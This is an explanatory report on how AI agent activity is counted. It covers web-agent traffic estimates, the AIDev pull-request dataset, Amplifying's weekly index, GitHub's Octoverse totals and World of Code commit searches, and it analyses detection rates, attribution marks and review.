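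*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. Amazon now also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

The day before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but people who sent it to shop on Amazon began to see a message about an unauthorised AI agent, so Amazon had found some way to recognise it. A large retailer that studies one agent may count visits that an infrastructure firm misses.

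The disputes also show why a maker might not want sites to recognise its agent. A site can use a single rule to block an agent that gives its name, as happened to Manus in the Davis test. But some retailers may give identified agents better access because they bring customers. Whether makers identify their agents will depend partly on which response becomes more common, and each change of policy will alter the counts.

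### How better recognition raises the count

When a detector fails to recognise an agent in an ordinary browser, it usually records a person. The published number of agent visits is therefore the real number multiplied by the share that the detector recognises, plus any people or other bots it mistakes for agents. Leaving those mistakes aside,

growth in the count = growth in actual use × change in the share recognised.

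HUMAN's count of agent traffic grew 79.5-fold. If the company recognised 10% of agent traffic in 2024 and 40% in 2025, actual use grew about 20-fold. If recognition instead fell from 40% to 20%, because the newer agents looked more like ordinary browsers, actual use grew 159-fold. HUMAN doesn't publish the share it recognised in either year.

There is some reason to suspect that HUMAN Security became better at detecting agents. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026), on the company's blog, mentions that HUMAN introduced AgenticTrust, a product that detects and manages agents, in late 2025. Agent traffic was growing fastest in those same months. HUMAN states that it applied the same method across the years it compares, but even with a constant method, it has to learn to recognise each new product. The company also has a commercial reason to emphasise agents, since it sells AgenticTrust.

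HUMAN's data show that recognisable agent traffic on its customers' sites went from almost none to a small, measurable amount during 2025, but not how much agent traffic there was in total or whether it grew 20-fold or 150-fold.

HUMAN could narrow the range by sending known agents through some of its customers' sites every few months and publishing the share that its detectors recognise. The Davis researchers ran about 7,000 such sessions in a university project. The company could also run its current detectors on stored data from 2024, where it kept enough detail, and publish the revised growth rate next to the original.

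Without such tests, the count of human visits is little help in spotting a change in the share of agents a site recognises. Suppose a site has a million visits a day from people and 1,000 from agents, and that it recognises 200 of the agents and counts the other 800 as people. If the agents' makers then adopt signed requests and the site recognises 900, its agent count rises by 350% overnight. Its count of people falls by only 0.07%, far less than the normal difference between a Tuesday and a Wednesday.

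## The AIDev count of pull requests opened by coding agents

Anyone can search public pull requests for the marks that coding agents leave, whereas outsiders can't repeat Cloudflare's or HUMAN Security's counts. Three researchers at Queen's University in Canada used such searches to build the AIDev dataset. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version, with 932,791 pull requests by five agents up to 1 August 2025, from 72,189 developers and 116,211 repositories.

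### How AIDev finds an agent

| Agent | What the search looks for | Pull requests by 22 June 2025 | By 1 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | A branch name starting with "codex/" | 411,621 | 814,522 |
| GitHub Copilot | A branch name starting with "copilot/", opened by Copilot's account | 16,531 | 50,447 |
| Cursor | A branch name starting with "cursor/" | 1,981 | 32,941 |
| Devin | Devin's own bot account | 24,893 | 29,744 |
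| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 1,509 | 5,137 |
| Total | | 456,535 | 932,791 |

A bot account is the most reliable of these marks. Branch names are less reliable, because a developer fixing a blinking text cursor might name her branch "cursor/blink". Li and colleagues excluded pull requests from before each agent's release, or from before 2025 where they found no release date. This removes accidental matches from before those dates, but later ones can remain. The count also misses pull requests where a developer renamed Codex's branch.

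The rule for Claude Code probably misses the most pull requests. It searches the pull request's text, but Claude Code normally puts its co-author line in the commit message, so the rule finds nothing unless the description repeats that line. *The Invisible Agent Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) compares Claude Code's 5,137 pull requests with a separate count of commits, which found 850,157 for Claude Code and only 843 for Codex.

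### A dataset that is mostly Codex

Codex opened 87% of AIDev's pull requests, so the total largely reflects the use of one product. OpenAI released it on 16 May 2025 as a cloud service. The user describes a task, the agent works on OpenAI's servers, and the result usually becomes a pull request. Claude Code and Cursor ran mainly on developers' own computers at the time, and Li and colleagues caution that GitHub data alone don't reliably show how people used them.

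AIDev doubled in size in less than six weeks because Codex kept opening pull requests at roughly the same pace. It opened about 10,800 a day in its first 38 days and about 10,100 a day in the next 40.

Codex's lead also depends on which repositories are included. GitHub users can star a repository, much like bookmarking it, and researchers often use stars to pick out projects that other people care about. In the June 2025 data, Codex had almost 17 times as many pull requests as Devin overall, but in repositories with at least 500 stars, Devin was slightly ahead, with 2,729 to Codex's 2,686.

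### What one pull request stands for

A pull request counts as one whether it corrects a spelling mistake or replaces a company's payment system. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, almost as many as the 176 the developer had submitted without one over three years. The agent's changes altered the structure of the code less often, so comparing the two counts probably overstates how much work the agent did.

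The same work can also produce no pull request. If the developer in the leap-day example had told her agent to add the fix directly to the main version of her library, the code would have been the same, but AIDev would have no record of it.

Sometimes a person decides whether to open the pull request. The cloud version of Codex can show the user a finished change, and the user then presses a button to open a pull request. Changes the user discards never appear on GitHub. An agent that opens its own pull requests at the start of a task leaves its failed attempts visible there, so it may look less reliable than Codex even if its code is just as good.

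Most of these pull requests are in little-known projects. Only 33,596 of the 932,791, or 3.6%, are in repositories with more than 100 stars. Many of the rest are probably in personal projects, where the developer is the only person who could review the change.

### How many get merged, and who looks at them

Li and colleagues compared pull requests by agents with those by people in repositories with at least 500 stars. Their human sample has about 6,600 pull requests from the same repositories, also from 2025.

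| | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 3.9 hours |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 0.3 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 2.2 hours |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 17.2 hours |

Projects merged agents' pull requests less often than people's, but the gap is smaller when counting only pull requests that had received a decision. Among those, projects merged 83% of people's, 75% of Codex's and 54% of Copilot's. The figures for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only 144 and 101 pull requests.

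Easy work also raised Codex's merge rate. Documentation made up 21.3% of its pull requests, compared with 7.8% of people's, and projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation pull requests. Excluding documentation lowers Codex's rate from 65% to about 59% and leaves the human rate at 77%.

A rejection doesn't always mean the agent did bad work. A 2026 study by Peralta and colleagues found clear agent failures behind only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests. Alam and colleagues report another common reason for not merging, which is that somebody else had already solved the problem.

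In these popular projects, 58.2% of agents' pull requests and 75.3% of people's had no recorded review of any kind. Missing reviews are not unique to agents, because experienced maintainers often merge their own work. Automated reviewers took part twice as often when an agent had opened the pull request (20.1% against 10.0%).

Half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged within 18 minutes, and Li and colleagues worry that reviews this fast are superficial. They may be right, but some users had probably read the change in Codex before they opened the pull request, and GitHub keeps no record of that.

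### Who comes back to fix the code

The number of merged pull requests is a poor measure of how much work people had to do afterwards. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, September 2026), a study from Deakin University in Australia, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from AIDev's popular projects.

For each merged pull request, the researchers looked for a later one in the same project that fixed a bug within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. A shared file is weak evidence that the second change repaired the first, so two of the researchers read 50 of these pairs and judged whether it did. They agreed on 45 of the 50. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the remaining 4,716 pairs. One researcher checked 60 of the fixes it identified and found that 54 were correct.

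Of the 4,505 agent merges that the researchers could follow for a full 30 days, 4.5% needed a confirmed fix. To compare agents with people, they used a shorter period that covered both. In that period, 3.7% of agent merges and 2.3% of human merges needed a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is large in relative terms but amounts to about 14 extra fixes per 1,000 merges.

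The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merges, people opened 27.4%, and other agents and bots opened 3%. People opened about 72 fixes for 4,505 merges, or 1.6 per 100. This is some evidence of human work behind the count, but not of people routinely fixing agents' merges.

The split doesn't show who noticed the bug. If a developer found it, worked out the cause and told Codex what to change, the fix would still count as Codex's. An agent's fix can also be miscounted as human if it has no recognisable mark, which may partly explain why people appear to have made 38.4% of the fixes to Codex's merged pull requests but only 5% of those to Copilot's.

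The commits inside the original pull requests suggest more human involvement. Among merged agent pull requests, excluding those from Codex, which doesn't sign its commits, 54.1% consisted entirely of agent-marked commits. The other 45.9% had at least one commit from a person, another kind of automated program or an agent that left no mark. No such figure exists for Codex, which opened most of the pull requests in AIDev.

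Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite Sawada and colleagues, who tracked 508 files that agents had created and attributed 83.2% of the commits to people. That figure covers all changes, including new features, so it is consistent with agents making most of the direct repairs.

### The Amplifying index

The AIDev data stop in the summer of 2025. Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents, runs similar searches every day and extends the series into late 2026. Its page *Agent Trends* (2026) gave 514,000 pull requests a week for Claude Code and 172,000 for Codex in August.

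That page lists four figures after each agent's name, without column headings. Claude Code's are 78,997, 514K, +1% and 2.5M. Based on the headings in Amplifying's other editions, these are almost certainly pull requests on the latest day, pull requests in the latest week, the weekly change, and commits in the latest week. Codex's last entry is "n/a", which fits this reading because Codex doesn't sign commits.

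The table below adds June figures from Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) and figures from the November and December editions of its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). Jules is Google's coding agent.

| Marked pull requests a week | September 2025 | June 2026 | August 2026 | Late October 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7,700 | 455,000 | 514,000 | 1.6 million | 1.9 million |
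| Codex | 82,000 | 125,000 | 172,000 | 318,000 | 286,000 |
| Cursor | | 28,462 | 89,205 | 119,000 | 107,000 |
| Jules | 2,600 | 56,720 | 22,843 | 23,134 | 9 |
| Copilot | | 16,869 | 13,954 | 12,025 | 170 |
| Devin | 680 | 8,291 | 7,845 | 10,623 | 14,774 |

Amplifying's *Methodology* explains that the counts for Copilot, Devin and Jules are exact, because those agents act through their own bots or workflows. The counts for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex are estimates. Estimates based on a mark the agent adds to its work can vary by 30% to 40% between runs when the totals reach the millions. Amplifying keeps its exact searches private, so outsiders can't rerun them as they can AIDev's.

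An "exact" count can still be wrong. The counts for Copilot and Jules, which come from different companies, both fell by about 99% or more in four weeks. It is much more likely that a mark or search used for the count stopped working than that nearly all users of both products left at once. Amplifying's December edition does not explain the collapse, and still calls Copilot's decline real because the data are exact. Amplifying had a similar failure in November 2025, when an old signal for Codex disappeared and the agent briefly seemed to vanish. The last believable figures for Copilot and Jules are from late October.

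Parts of the December text are also out of date, so the weekly table is the better source. The text puts Codex at 135,000 to 155,000 pull requests a week, about half the figure in its own table. It gives Claude Code an all-time total of 4.2 million pull requests, a number it would now open in little more than two weeks.

Amplifying's estimates of agents' share of all public pull requests vary even more. They rose from 17.4% in June to 32.5% in late September, then fell to 21% at the end of October, according to the November edition, and 17.8% a month later. Each estimate comes from samples of the 1,000 most recent pull requests. On one day at the end of November, 17.5% of all new public pull requests carried Claude Code's mark. Combined with Claude Code's 1.9 million pull requests a week, that share implies a weekly total of about 11 million, or some 1,100 a minute. Each sample therefore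 covers roughly one minute of GitHub activity, and a single script opening many pull requests could shift the result.

### Why Claude Code passed Codex

In AIDev's last 40 days, Codex opened 111 pull requests for every one opened by Claude Code. In late November 2026, Claude Code had almost seven for every one by Codex, a more than 700-fold change in the ratio.

Better detection explains part of this. AIDev's figures for those 40 days average about 70,000 Codex pull requests a week, close to Amplifying's 82,000 for September 2025. For Claude Code, they average about 635 a week, compared with Amplifying's 7,700. Claude Code's use may have grown in between, but a twelvefold rise within about two months is unlikely when Codex barely grew. Amplifying finds Claude Code pull requests by matching standard text in them, which probably catches many that AIDev's search missed. Detection could therefore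 account for up to a factor of ten.

The remaining factor of about 70 arose within Amplifying's own series, and product design must have contributed. *AI agent metrics*, by Swarmia, which sells tools for measuring software teams, lists several versions of Claude that can now open pull requests: one on the web, one that runs inside GitHub's automation service, and one that GitHub has offered since February 2026. Work that would once have ended as a commit on somebody's laptop can now end as a pull request. Codex has a command-line version whose work leaves no public mark, so a user who moves to it from the cloud service drops out of the count, even if she uses Codex more than before.

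Use also grew a great deal. Claude Code's weekly pull request count tripled between August and late October, an increase far larger than the 30% to 40% error in the estimates. GitHub's separate count of agent pull requests rose sixfold between March and September.

Some of the newer use may not be office work. From May to August, Claude Code's daily average was 10.5% lower at weekends than on weekdays. When Amplifying extended the same average to late October, it was 1.3% higher at weekends. Unless the earlier estimates were revised, weekend days in September and October must have been about 11% busier than weekdays to move the average that far. Hobby projects, scheduled jobs or a few large bursts could explain the change.

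AgentPack, a research dataset of individual code edits, shows no reversal. It contains 1.07 million edits by Claude Code and 670,000 by Codex from April to October 2025, so by this measure Claude Code was already ahead while Codex dominated AIDev.

### GitHub's own totals

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October, says that agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. GitHub can count all pull requests, while AIDev and Amplifying's weekly table don't show the total.

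Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that GitHub counts a pull request if a detectable agent wrote its first draft, and treats the result as a minimum. A person may have rewritten the draft completely before anyone merged it. GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

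If agents' 110 million pull requests were more than 40% of the total, GitHub had fewer than 275 million new pull requests in September. The same calculation for March gives about 18 million from agents and 108 million in total. Because the total also grew, the number from agents could grow sixfold while their share rose less than two and a half times.

If agents' share was between 40% and 50%, pull requests without a detected agent also increased, from about 90 million in March to between 110 and 165 million in September. Some of the increase probably came from agents that GitHub failed to detect, though people may also have been writing more code.

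The public counts also capture only a small share of GitHub's totals. The six agents in Amplifying's table opened about 2.1 million marked pull requests in the last week of October, which is about 9 million a month, or 8% of GitHub's 110 million. Private repositories probably account for most of the difference, and GitHub can also use internal records that outsiders can't search. AIDev, which was smaller still, was growing by about 360,000 pull requests a month in its final weeks, while projects on GitHub merged 43 million a month in 2025, according to heise's *GitHub* (2025). The first figure counts opened pull requests and the second counts merged ones, but AIDev's agents clearly accounted for no more than about 1% of pull requests on GitHub.

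GitHub sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. It published the 40% figure at its developer conference on the day it launched a new version, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe*. Outsiders can't check the count, but they can see that it rose over the same months as Amplifying's count.

The 40% doesn't measure how much code agents write without supervision. Rojas says agents' pull requests go through the same review process as any other, but many projects have no review process. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. In its headline, Amplifying says most merged agent work "still passes a human", although the other 56% had no such review.

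Amplifying estimates that developers merge about 85% of Codex's pull requests across public GitHub, while Li and colleagues found that they merged 65% in popular projects in 2025. Codex has improved since then, but Amplifying's figure also includes pull requests that developers merge from their own agents in projects nobody else uses. GitHub reports 1.3 billion merged pull requests for the year to September 2026. If it also published how many of them an agent had opened and a second person had approved, outsiders could begin to tell how much agent work other people check.

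## The World of Code count of agent commits in 180 million repositories

AIDev misses changes that agents commit directly to a project's main branch without a pull request. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) instead looked for commits in World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and smaller hosts.

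The researchers used three snapshots of the World of Code archive. The first, from December 2024, is older than most of today's coding agents, and the researchers found nothing when they searched it for Claude Code and Codex. The second runs to October 2025, with some commits from November. The third covers December 2025 to April 2026. Developers often copy a whole repository to work on it separately, so the researchers merged these copies, called forks, with the originals before counting.

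### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus sort agents by the trace they mainly leave.

| Trace | What the search looks for | Example from the December 2024 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent's own address as the commit's author | OpenHands: 7,972 commits |
| Message signature | A fixed phrase or co-author line in the commit message | Replit: 385,668 commits |
| Author-name suffix | A tag after the developer's name, such as "(aider)" | Aider: 25,215 commits by 355 developers |
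| Configuration file only | A file of settings or instructions for the agent | GitHub Copilot: 92,276 projects |

The first three traces identify individual commits, but a configuration file identifies only a project, and developers may add one without using the agent. In the third snapshot, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of them had at least one commit with Claude's mark. In the other projects, developers may have switched the mark off, committed the agent's work themselves or not used the agent at all.

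File counts are much less useful. Those 21,078 projects produced 888,177 file records because every edit to a file creates a new version, and one project had 5,820 distinct versions. The researchers also report that Copilot's files more than doubled, from 92,276 to 211,166. But the doubling may not be real, because elsewhere they give the first number as a count of projects, while the second counts file versions.

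A user can change which kind of trace an agent leaves. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) gives settings that make Claude Code the author of its commits and remove the co-author line. A search of author addresses would find commits made with these settings, but a search of commit messages would miss them.

### 850,157 commits or 28,154

In the second snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits with Anthropic's address in the author field. Searching commit messages for Claude Code's signature added about 822,000. The combined total was 850,157, or 30 times the count from the author search alone. In the third snapshot, the combined total was 25 times that snapshot's author-search count.

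The gap is so wide because Claude Code normally leaves the developer as the commit's author and adds its own name to the commit message. Searching only by account, as researchers do for older bots, would have ranked it fifth among agents in the second snapshot. Searching by both account and commit message ranked it second, behind Copilot's agent.

In Khosravani and Mockus's figures for Claude Code, the two searches had 21,971 commits in common, so the message search alone would have found about 844,000, more than 99% of the total. These figures don't support their conclusion that no single method captures more than a fraction of agent activity. A single method can be enough for one agent if it searches for the right mark, but that mark varies between agents.

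A small change in a search pattern can affect the count even more than the choice of method. The first pattern for Replit found four commits in the second snapshot. Adding another line that Replit puts in its messages raised the count to 312,705.

A search for "codex" returned commits unrelated to the agent, so the researchers accepted only two exact phrases. That left 843 commits in the second snapshot and 731 in the third. The narrower search may miss real Codex commits. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how to make the command-line version of Codex add a co-author line, and neither phrase matches the line in that example.

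### Known precision, unknown recall

Precision is the share of a search's results that are correct. Khosravani and Mockus measured it by sampling results and checking almost 500 of them by hand.

| Trace | Precision, second snapshot | Precision, third snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% | 100% |
| Message signature | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Author-name suffix | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | Not checked | 92.0% |

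The 75% precision estimate comes from a small sample of 80 commits, with a 95% confidence interval of 64.5% to 83.2%. It also covers several agents, while the 850,157 commits are all Claude Code's. Leaving out Replit raises the estimate to 77.6%. If that applied to Claude Code's whole total, about 660,000 of its commits would be genuine, still more than 23 times the bot-account count. Claude Code's signature is quite distinctive, so its precision is probably higher.

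Recall is the share of all agent commits that a search finds. Measuring it requires a complete list of agent commits, including those without a mark, and nobody has one for public code. Khosravani and Mockus therefore call their total a lower bound. That is reasonable if unmarked agent commits outnumber the false matches, which seems very likely.

One project with a known total suggests how low recall can be. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an effort to turn a mathematical proof into code that a computer can check. Language models generated all 2,778 commits in its repository, but only 788 of them (28.4%) had an agent's name as author or co-author. Even a perfect search for marks would have missed more than 70% of the agents' commits. In the project's early months, agents ran in the developers' own terminals and committed under the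 developers' names, and the team set up separate identities for them only later. One research project can't represent public code in general.

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) used 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories to test whether a program could recognise unmarked agent commits from their content. They hid the marks, trained several detectors and tried them on repositories the detectors hadn't seen.

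Agents made 5.9% of the commits in the main test. The most precise detector found about half of these, and only 33.2% of the commits it flagged came from agents. At these rates, agents would have made 59 of every 1,000 commits. The detector would flag about 88 commits, 29 made by agents and 59 by people.

The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median message had 73 words and people's had 10. Horikawa and colleagues then compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month. They scored the detectors by how often they ranked an agent's commit above a person's, where guessing gives 50%. For Claude Code, the two detectors they tested this way scored 54% and 60%.

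These commits had marks until the researchers hid them. Developers who remove marks may also write shorter messages, which would make their agents' commits even harder to recognise. Recall will therefore stay unknown unless toolmakers or developers disclose more.

### Touched by an agent or written by one

A mark on a commit is good evidence that an agent took part, but not of how much of the code the agent wrote. In the leap-day fix, for example, the developer might have rewritten one of the two changed lines before telling the agent to commit. The commit would have the same co-author line as if the agent had written both.

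Khosravani and Mockus tried to estimate how often a commit with an agent's signature is mainly a person's work. Of the commits found by message signature and confirmed as genuine, they judged 139 to be mainly the agent's work and 7 to be a person's work with the agent as co-author. The human-written share is therefore 4.8%, though a sample of this size is compatible with anything from about 2% to 10%. They could look only at the commit, its message and the project, none of which records who typed what. They recommend the safer description "agent-touched" for such commits.

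Squash merging, in which a project combines all the commits in a pull request into one, makes authorship even harder to establish. If a person wrote four of the commits and an agent wrote one, the combined commit may carry the agent's name or only the person's.

The lack of an agent mark on a commit is weak evidence that a human wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI had only completed lines of code. None of the commits had a mark, so a census would count them all as human. They also cite a check of 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human, which found an explicit agent identifier in 5% of them.

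### Different agents in commits and pull requests

Khosravani and Mockus set their second snapshot beside AIDev's count of pull requests.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Marked commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex is by far the largest agent in one column and almost absent from the other, and Claude Code is nearly the reverse. Robbes and colleagues found the same contrast with GitHub's own search on 20 October 2025. They counted 2.1 million matches for branches with Codex's prefix but 305 commits with its address, compared with 20,700 branches and 2.7 million commits for Claude Code. They explain that Claude Code's workflow included pull requests only from 29 September 2025, after the AIDev data ends.

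Khosravani and Mockus attribute the low commit counts for Codex and Cursor to squash merging. Suppose an agent adds a co-author line to each of five commits in a pull request. When the maintainer squash-merges it, the main branch gets one new commit with a new message. Instead of five marked commits, the main branch then has one if the new message keeps the co-author lines, or none if it leaves them out.

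This can't be the main explanation for Codex, because its cloud version doesn't sign its commits, so there was no mark for the merge to remove. Squash merging also doesn't always hide an agent. Copilot's agent opens pull requests from its own account, and GitHub normally makes that account the author of the squashed commit. Horikawa and colleagues found 27,179 commits by that account on the main branches of 697 repositories.

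The text that remains after a merge also changes over time. Copilot begins many of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and squashed messages often include that line. The share of Copilot's commit messages containing it fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April, then recovered. Searching for this line to measure Copilot's activity would have made that activity appear to fall that spring.

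Khosravani and Mockus found no Cursor commits at least partly because of how they searched. They looked for "[cursor]" after the commit author's name. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for the address of Cursor's agent and got 40,700 matches.

The columns cover different periods, since AIDev's data end on 1 August 2025 and the commits continue into November. When Khosravani and Mockus compared the two sources over AIDev's period alone, they found Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories, while AIDev had Claude Code pull requests from 1,915. They calculated that a search of pull requests would miss 79% of the repositories with Claude Code commits.

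The paper's description of the two populations as "nearly disjoint" is fair for Codex, because its commit search found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories. For Claude Code, most of the repositories in AIDev are also among those with marked commits. If AIDev missed 79% of the 7,102 repositories with marked Claude Code commits, it included about 1,490 of them, which is more than three-quarters of its 1,915 Claude Code repositories.

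### Devin's features and fixes

Agents also seem to do different kinds of work in the two sources. Devin is the most useful case because it appears in large numbers in both. Khosravani and Mockus used the labels that developers and agents often put at the start of a title or message, such as "feat" for a new feature and "fix" for a bug fix.

| Share of Devin's labelled work | Pull requests | Commits |
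|---|---|---|
| New features | 45% | 21% |
| Bug fixes | 27% | 46% |

Khosravani and Mockus conclude that how people deploy an agent largely determines the work it appears to do. They consider the reversal too large to be a sampling accident, although the pull requests and commits don't come from matched repositories. The pull requests also date from before August 2025, while the commits are from the following winter and spring, when Devin's users may have been giving it different tasks.

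A simpler explanation is that pull requests and commits count the same work differently. Suppose Devin opens a pull request titled "feat: export calendar". Its first commit adds the export, and the next three fix mistakes found in testing. Counting pull requests gives one feature and no fixes, while counting commits gives one feature and three fixes. Matching Devin's pull requests to their commits would show how much of the reversal this explains.

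Khosravani and Mockus found words associated with bug fixes in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 41.8% of people's commits in the same projects. They take this as a sign that developers use the agent heavily for maintenance. But some of the difference may reflect Claude Code's longer messages, since a 73-word message has many more chances to include a word like "fix" than a 10-word message does.

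### Growth from 2025 to 2026

Khosravani and Mockus give Claude Code's change between the second and third snapshots as +4%, from 850,157 commits to 886,122. The first total covers about eight months, starting with the product's launch in March 2025, and the second covers five. Per month, the figures are

850,157 ÷ 8 ≈ 106,000 and 886,122 ÷ 5 ≈ 177,000,

a rise of about two-thirds. The archive had only about half of April's commits when the snapshot closed, so the true rise was probably larger. The same correction turns Devin's published fall of 54% into a rise of about 9%, because its first total covers roughly twelve months.

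These monthly averages are still only a rough guide to growth. Claude Code was new in spring 2025, so its average for that year is well below its autumn level.

Oddly, Replit, Jules and Aider, like Claude Code, have almost the same total in both snapshots, although the periods differ in length. The third snapshot's total for all eight agents averages 355,000 commits a month, but Khosravani and Mockus describe the peak as only "over 320,000". If the third snapshot included older commits, the monthly comparison would be invalid. They report that no commit appears in both snapshots, and they plan to release their code, so others should be able to check.

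Agent-marked commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding traditional bots. These percentages cover only the 315,426 projects that had at least one agent-marked commit during the period, so the share across all public code would be lower. If those projects produced a tenth of all commits, for example, agents would have made about 0.7% of the total in March.

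Horikawa and colleagues report a similar rise in a different group of projects. In their monthly tests, which compared Claude Code only with people, its share of commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8% by August 2026. They chose mature projects with at least 100 stars and at least one pull request by an agent, so this share can't be applied to all of GitHub either.

### The 2.7 million matches on GitHub

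Robbes and colleagues' GitHub search for Claude's address returned 2.7 million commits, more than three times the 850,157 in World of Code at almost the same date. They warn that GitHub's totals are imprecise and may include false positives. The totals for other marks also differ, with GitHub's higher for some and lower for others.

| Mark | GitHub search, 20 October 2025 | World of Code, second snapshot |
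|---|---|---|
| Claude's address anywhere in the commit | 2.7 million | 850,157 |
| Claude as author | 38,200 | 28,154 |
| Devin | 14,800 | 215,998 |
| Jules | 10,100 | 209,911 |

World of Code has far more commits by Devin and Jules than the GitHub search found. This is probably because Robbes and colleagues searched commit messages for the agents' names, while Khosravani and Mockus counted commits made by the agents' accounts. The GitHub figures are therefore no more complete than those from World of Code.

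Part of the gap for Claude Code exists because World of Code is slow to collect recent commits. Khosravani and Mockus estimate that 15% to 46% of later commits are missing from the archive. If the same share of Claude Code's commits was missing, the full total would be between 1 million and 1.6 million.

The archive is also missing entire repositories. The researchers expect the next snapshot to add about 60 million, a third as many as it already has. New personal projects are especially likely to be missing, and many people use Claude Code for these.

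Forks would widen the gap further. If a marked commit exists in an original repository and four forks, Khosravani and Mockus count it once, while a search that returned every copy would count it five times. The 2.7 million may include such repeats, but neither team measured how many.

Missing repositories probably aren't the whole explanation, because the two counts of commits with Claude as author are fairly close. If the archive simply lacked two-thirds of all projects, its count of these commits should also be about two-thirds too low. The GitHub figure may even be too high, since it can include commits by people named Claude.

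The two sources together support a total of very roughly one to three million marked Claude Code commits by late October 2025. The archive's coverage may have worsened since then. Amplifying counted 2.5 million such commits in one week of August 2026, about 60 times the archive's weekly average for the preceding winter and spring. Growth explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

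### Marks as product defaults

Most developers probably keep their tool's default setting, so the number of marked commits depends heavily on toolmakers' choices. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 13,617 commits whose messages mentioned AI. The choice of tool was the strongest predictor of whether a message explicitly credited AI with the work, which only 31% did. Another 68% merely mentioned a tool, as in "add Copilot support", so a search for tool names would mostly find commits that credit no agent.

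| Tool | Mark in the commit message | What users can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Co-author line, on by default | Reword or remove it |
| Claude Code, cloud and remote sessions | Link to the session, on by default | Remove it separately |
| Cursor | Co-author line | Users and administrators can turn it off |
| Codex, command-line version | Co-author line | Add, reword or blank it |
| Visual Studio Code | Co-author line for Copilot | Turn it on or off; the default changed in three consecutive releases |

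Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* explains that commits and pull requests have separate attribution settings. A user who blanks only the commit setting disappears from a count of commits but still appears in a count of pull requests. A company can also apply the same settings to every employee's computer, so one administrator could remove the attribution for hundreds of developers.

People have different reasons for removing the mark. In *Keep Claude Code out of your commit messages for good*, Clermont (2026) says he doesn't want Claude credited because he reviews all the code he submits and takes full responsibility for it. He has seen many developers write an instruction for the model to leave the line out, only for the line to return a few hours into a session. Their projects may therefore contain both marked and unmarked commits by the same agent, even though they used it the same way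 for both.

Toolmakers can change the count by rewording the mark, even if they leave it on. In November 2026 the developer blog VelvetShark reported that Claude Code's standard co-author line names the model, such as "Claude Opus 5.5". Khosravani and Mockus describe searching for the older form, which gives the name only as "Claude". If they applied that pattern literally to the 2026 snapshot, they would have missed commits with the newer line unless those commits also carried Claude Code's other signature. Horikawa and colleagues search for "Co-Authored-By: Claude" without requiring the email address to follow immediately, so their rule finds both forms.

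The changed default in Visual Studio Code, which credited Copilot even with people's own work, had the opposite effect. The change dates from March 2026, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. heise online's *WTF* reports that even the intended rule was broad, covering any use of Copilot, including when it completed a line as the developer typed. Some users deleted the co-author line by hand, but it reappeared in the published commit.

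The false marks remain after the bug is fixed, because correcting a published commit means rewriting the project's history. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request to replace one such message in a project hosted by 3GPP, which sets mobile-phone standards. Most projects are unlikely to make such corrections. Researchers who count commits made from the Copilot agent's own account avoid the falsely marked commits, but those who search for Copilot's co-author line should treat the affected months separately.

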